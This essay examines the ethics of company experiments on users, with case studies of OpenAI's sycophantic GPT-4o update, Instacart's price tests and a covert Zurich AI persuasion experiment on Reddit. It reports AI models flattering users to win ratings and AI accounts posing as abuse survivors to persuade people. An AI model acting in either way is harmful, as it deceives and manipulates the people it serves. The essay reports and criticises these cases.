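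Another 500 Germans then voted on what to do for 200 real households in the programme, and the researchers would carry out one vote drawn at random. Voters could also choose to keep the existing letter, which the survey had not offered. Even so, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a separate group of 75 policymakers and practitioners.

The contrast between 39% and 72% is a little less dramatic than it looks. In the survey, 53% thought the letter was the most moral option and 8% the reminder, but people who preferred the letter didn't necessarily think the experiment was wrong. The voters also had some financial interest in the results. The researchers planned to invite some of them back and pay them for accurately predicting how many households would replace their appliances, which is easier with experimental data. But voters with a 90% chance of an invitation were not detectably keener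 on the experiment than those with a 10% chance.

The stakes for the households were low, and the voters were choosing for other people. Their votes show that they were willing to have others experimented on to find out what works, but not whether they would agree to take part themselves. In the initial survey, 8% thought an experiment was the most moral option in the genetic testing scenario, compared with 46% in a poverty relief scenario. People were more willing to support experiments when they found the topic less morally charged, and less willing when they thought the effects of the policies were already well known.

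Officials may avoid experiments because they expect opposition, whether or not people would actually object. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, a study of Norwegian government agencies, describes political worries that the public will not accept randomization. The agencies found it easier to introduce a programme of uncertain value on a large scale than to phase it in so that researchers could evaluate it.

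### How much disapproval should count

Vignettes let researchers isolate the effect of a description by changing one detail, showing each version to a random group and comparing the ratings. A short scenario also resembles the way most people hear about a company's experiment, which is from a headline after it is over. Meyer and colleagues think real reactions may be harsher than those in their surveys, because journalists often describe experiments in more inflammatory terms. But a rating given in a minute or two can't show whether people would stop using a product, or whether they would change their minds after hearing the reasons for a test. Participants also have nothing at stake, because they are judging what happens to invented patients and employees, not learning that a company has experimented on them.

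Even a perfect measure of disapproval would not settle whether experiments are ethical. Some people object because of a false belief, for example that the director must already know whether badges or posters work better. The assumption is understandable, since a manager who chooses one policy for everyone appears to have a reason, and participants weren't told that the choice was a guess. In practice it often is, because companies are bad at predicting which changes will help. Some people also object to the lack of consent, but Meyer points out that nobody asks for consent to an untested policy either.

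Other objections to experiments are stronger. Removing a breast and removing only the tumour can be equally effective treatments for breast cancer, but they differ in ways that matter to patients. A woman may reasonably refuse to let chance decide between them, as Meyer and colleagues accept. People who weren't told about an experiment can also have a valid complaint, even if they didn't think to make the same complaint about a policy. This may be a reason for companies to give more notice of both.

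People's approval does not settle whether an experiment is ethical either. The participants in *Critical condition* accepted some experiments that involved deception, but that does not give a company permission to deceive anyone else. Simonsohn advises companies that are unsure whether a version is acceptable to survey their users. Such a survey could show that a test will cause outrage, but it is less likely to reveal harm to a small group, because most respondents would not belong to that group.

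## What changes when the product being tested is an AI system

In April 2025, OpenAI tried a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users, and they liked it. The company released it to everyone but began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. Meyer's defence of testing assumes that it would be acceptable to give either version to everyone. A company testing a chatbot may not know whether that is true, because each user gets different answers and the company may have trained the chatbot on users' reactions.

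### The update that users preferred

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model wrote responses to a prompt, reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflected whether an answer was correct or safe, and others whether users liked it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

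Before launching an update to its model, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, had experienced staff chat with the model, and ran a small A/B test. The test compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use. The update did well on most of the automated evaluations and in the A/B test. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for it. Managers had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and they decided to launch the update.

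OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was reinforcing people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged a risk to mental health but did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

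Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the A/B test was badly run. It correctly showed that users liked the new version, but people often like being agreed with. The test was also a poor check on the training, because both used thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn those ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it gives better advice. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule its testers on the basis of its metrics.

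In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer test might have helped, as it did when Facebook tested a feed with more clickbait. But it would also have exposed the test group to the flattery for longer, and some of those users might never have tired of it.

The people in the test were treated no worse than the hundreds of millions who got the update afterwards, so Meyer's claim that a test does no extra wrong holds here. But the test did not show which version was better for users, and finding that out is her main reason for testing.

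### Tests that change while they run

The two models in OpenAI's A/B test stayed the same while it ran, and people decided what to do with the result. Companies can instead use a multi-armed bandit, a method that keeps moving users towards whichever version is scoring better.

Suppose 1,000 people have tried each of two chatbots, and 500 liked A while 520 liked B. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so if the company had no earlier reason to favour either, there is roughly an 81% chance that B is really more popular. Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, would therefore give B to about 81% of the next users. If the percentages were the same after 10,000 people had tried each chatbot, B's share would rise above 99%.

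A bandit gives fewer people the less popular version, which is a real advantage if popularity is a good measure of what helps them. If it isn't, a bandit can move people to a worse version sooner. One that counted thumbs-up ratings would have started moving users to the flattering GPT-4o without a launch meeting where anyone could raise the testers' doubts.

A personalised system estimates which version suits each kind of user, or each individual. Someone who gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot agrees with them will get more agreement. The system's average ratings could look excellent even if it gave the most flattering answers to the people most likely to act on them.

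Training on feedback differs from both methods because developers don't write version B themselves. In Bing's headline test, an employee could read both headlines before any user saw them. Training, by contrast, changes the model's behavior in ways its developers have to discover. OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. It froze and tested the model after training, so it had a chance to stop. With a model that kept learning from its users after release, that chance would be less obvious.

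### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery and pickup company, bought Eversight in 2022 and began offering retailers its AI software for testing prices. Instacart assured them on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

The think tank Groundwork Collaborative revealed the tests by working with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, as described in its report *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In five sessions in September 2025, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their Instacart baskets at the same time, then sent in screenshots. About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

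CBS News reported that all 437 volunteers had been exposed to price experiments, but the investigators had complete enough data to analyse only 193. They estimated that the tests could cost a family $1,200 a year, which is about 7% of a family's annual grocery bill and matches the roughly 7% variation in basket totals. But that is the gap between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random in short tests, as it said, few families would consistently get the highest total.

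Instacart also said that most customers saw the standard price. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, the test gave some people a discount. But at a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% got one of the two lowest basket totals. The screenshots prove that prices differed, but they can't show whether the tests made groceries more expensive on average.

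The investigators found no sign that prices depended on age, race, gender or income, which fits Instacart's statement that its price tests used no personal data. But their volunteers weren't representative of the country, and a sample of 193 could miss small differences.

Instacart offered every shopper at a Washington Safeway a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price varied by shopper and was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59. If some of those original prices were invented, Instacart was showing people false discounts, which looks worse than the price gaps.

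The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, told CBS it was "disturbed" by the press reports. Instacart then stopped offering retailers the technology, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

People post an opinion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum. They described the experiment in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

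The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three arms. In the generic arm, AI models received only the post. In the personalised arm, another model first estimated the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third arm used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, used an AI judge to pick one in a knockout tournament, and published the winner.

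| Source of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The human figure comes from ordinary forum comments, not a randomly assigned control group. People choose which posts to answer, and they may write a quick remark where the AI wrote a full argument. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest were later deleted. The AI was probably more persuasive than the typical commenter, but the evidence for "six times as persuasive" is weaker. The comparison between arms is more reliable, and it shows no clear benefit from personalisation. The personalised arm, for which the researchers profiled strangers, did about one percentage point better, which could easily be chance.

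The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Yet 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* showed that one AI account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In their instructions to the profiling model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

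The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But according to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead even though the forum banned undisclosed AI comments.

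Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and that the lead researcher left the university that September, before the experiment began. The university therefore denied responsibility for the experiment. That seems inconsistent with what the university told the forum's moderators, which was that the lead researcher had received a formal warning.

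The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and asked the university to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university replied that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried that people would no longer trust that humans had written the forum's posts. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

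The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. That method can't show how real users respond, but it doesn't deceive anyone.

### Covert and open persuasion

The Zurich team said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Some evidence suggests that disclosure interferes with studies less than researchers fear. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points on the study's scale. But this warning was about the AI's aim, while Reddit users would have learned the more basic fact that the sympathetic stranger replying to them was a machine.

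A chatbot could also influence people slowly, without starting an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

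Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Open persuasion by AI can be powerful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But users can't refuse covert persuasion the way they can end an open argument.

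The covert result is reassuring about one policy over two months, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that someone consults for years on many subjects. One percentage point can also matter at a large company, since it would be a million people out of 100 million users.

### Which of Meyer's premises survive

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, so by its own standards it could not acceptably have given everyone the flattering GPT-4o. It didn't know the model would behave this way. A company therefore has to investigate Meyer's first premise, that either version would be acceptable for everyone, before it tests an AI system on the public. If the system is personalised, nobody can read every version in advance, but a reviewer can still judge the rule that tailors it. A rule such as "Guess each person's ethnicity and use it to change their mind" is objectionable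 whatever comments it produces. "Give people the answers they rate highly" sounds harmless, but its effects are much harder to foresee.

Her second premise, that nobody has good evidence that one version is worse, is usually true when a test begins. It can become false during a test with no end date, and a bandit will respond only to evidence about the outcome it measures. When effects are slow, the premise may stay true for years because nobody has measured the harm, so it doesn't show that the harm is absent.

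Meyer argues that people don't consent to untested changes either. That argument still applies to OpenAI and Instacart, which change their products all the time, but not to the Zurich researchers, who had no product to improve. Without their experiment, the forum's users would have been left alone. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), describes taking part in research as providing a service, and says that people must hear about even low risks before they take part.

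Price tests are a problem for the last premise, that each person gets only what the company could have given them anyway. A shop may charge everyone either $3.99 or $4.89 for crackers, but shoppers were angry about paying more than someone else for the same box at the same moment, and only the test creates that inequality. Instacart replied that retailers have long tested prices in physical stores, which is true, though customers there can at least see the same shelf. The tests also resemble the casino experiment that Meyer excludes from her defence. Instacart advertised that Eversight could raise the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%.

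### What the proposed remedies would have caught

| Remedy | GPT-4o | Instacart | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board that can block a test or launch | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Notice and opt-out | No | Partly | Yes |
| DETOUR Act | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act's consent rules | No | No | Probably not |

The Zurich ethics committee gave good advice but could not enforce it. A company review board would need the power to enforce its advice and members willing to ask what the metrics leave out. A review board at OpenAI would have seen the same excellent A/B results as the managers, so it would have helped only if it had also heard from the uneasy testers and taken them seriously. One at Instacart could have asked why the same bottle of ketchup had four original prices.

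Notice would have let Reddit users decide whether to argue with a machine. It would have done little for GPT-4o users, because those who opted out of the A/B test would have received the same model at launch. An option to keep the old version would have protected them better. Publicity ended Instacart's price tests, but the most relevant disclosure law might not have applied to them. New York requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and Instacart says its tests assigned prices at random. Representative Greg Casar's federal bill, introduced in July 2025, has the same gap because it would ban individual prices based on personal data or behaviour.

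The DETOUR Act is the US proposal aimed most directly at company experiments. It would require large online platforms to get informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments, to disclose such experiments regularly, and to set up an independent review board. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in 2019, and versions followed in 2021 and 2023, but none became law. It covers services with more than 100 million users in a month. Instacart probably fell below that threshold, since it handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024, or about 25 million a month. The Zurich researchers weren't a platform, so the bill wouldn't have applied to them either. OpenAI was large enough and might have needed consent for its small A/B test, but the bill's experiment rules would not have covered the far more damaging release to 500 million people.

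Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, let companies test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The company must submit a plan to a public authority, and the test can last six months, with one possible extension of six more, so it cannot run indefinitely. The rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, but not grocery prices or general chatbots. The Act set August 2026 as their starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, but the proposed delay did not cover these two articles, which are in a separate chapter.

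### Whether heavy review would backfire

A large platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year starts about 40 every working day, too many for any board to examine properly. If the law required a long review for tests but none for ordinary releases, a company in a hurry could avoid the delay by giving the new version to everyone. Users would then face the same risks, and nobody would have a control group to measure them. The public might not welcome such a law. In the survey by Heck and colleagues, people preferred a test of autonomous vehicles to the policy they liked less.

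It is uncertain how often companies would abandon testing. A company would accept a lot of paperwork to run a test as profitable as Bing's headline test. Companies would be most likely to drop tests that look for harm, such as a two-year study of whether flattery makes people lonelier, because these tests cost money and may produce bad news.

Companies could reduce this problem by reviewing risky changes whether or not they test them. OpenAI, for example, promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Unlike most people in A/B tests, volunteers can consent, but they may be more confident and critical than the users a flattering chatbot is most likely to hurt.
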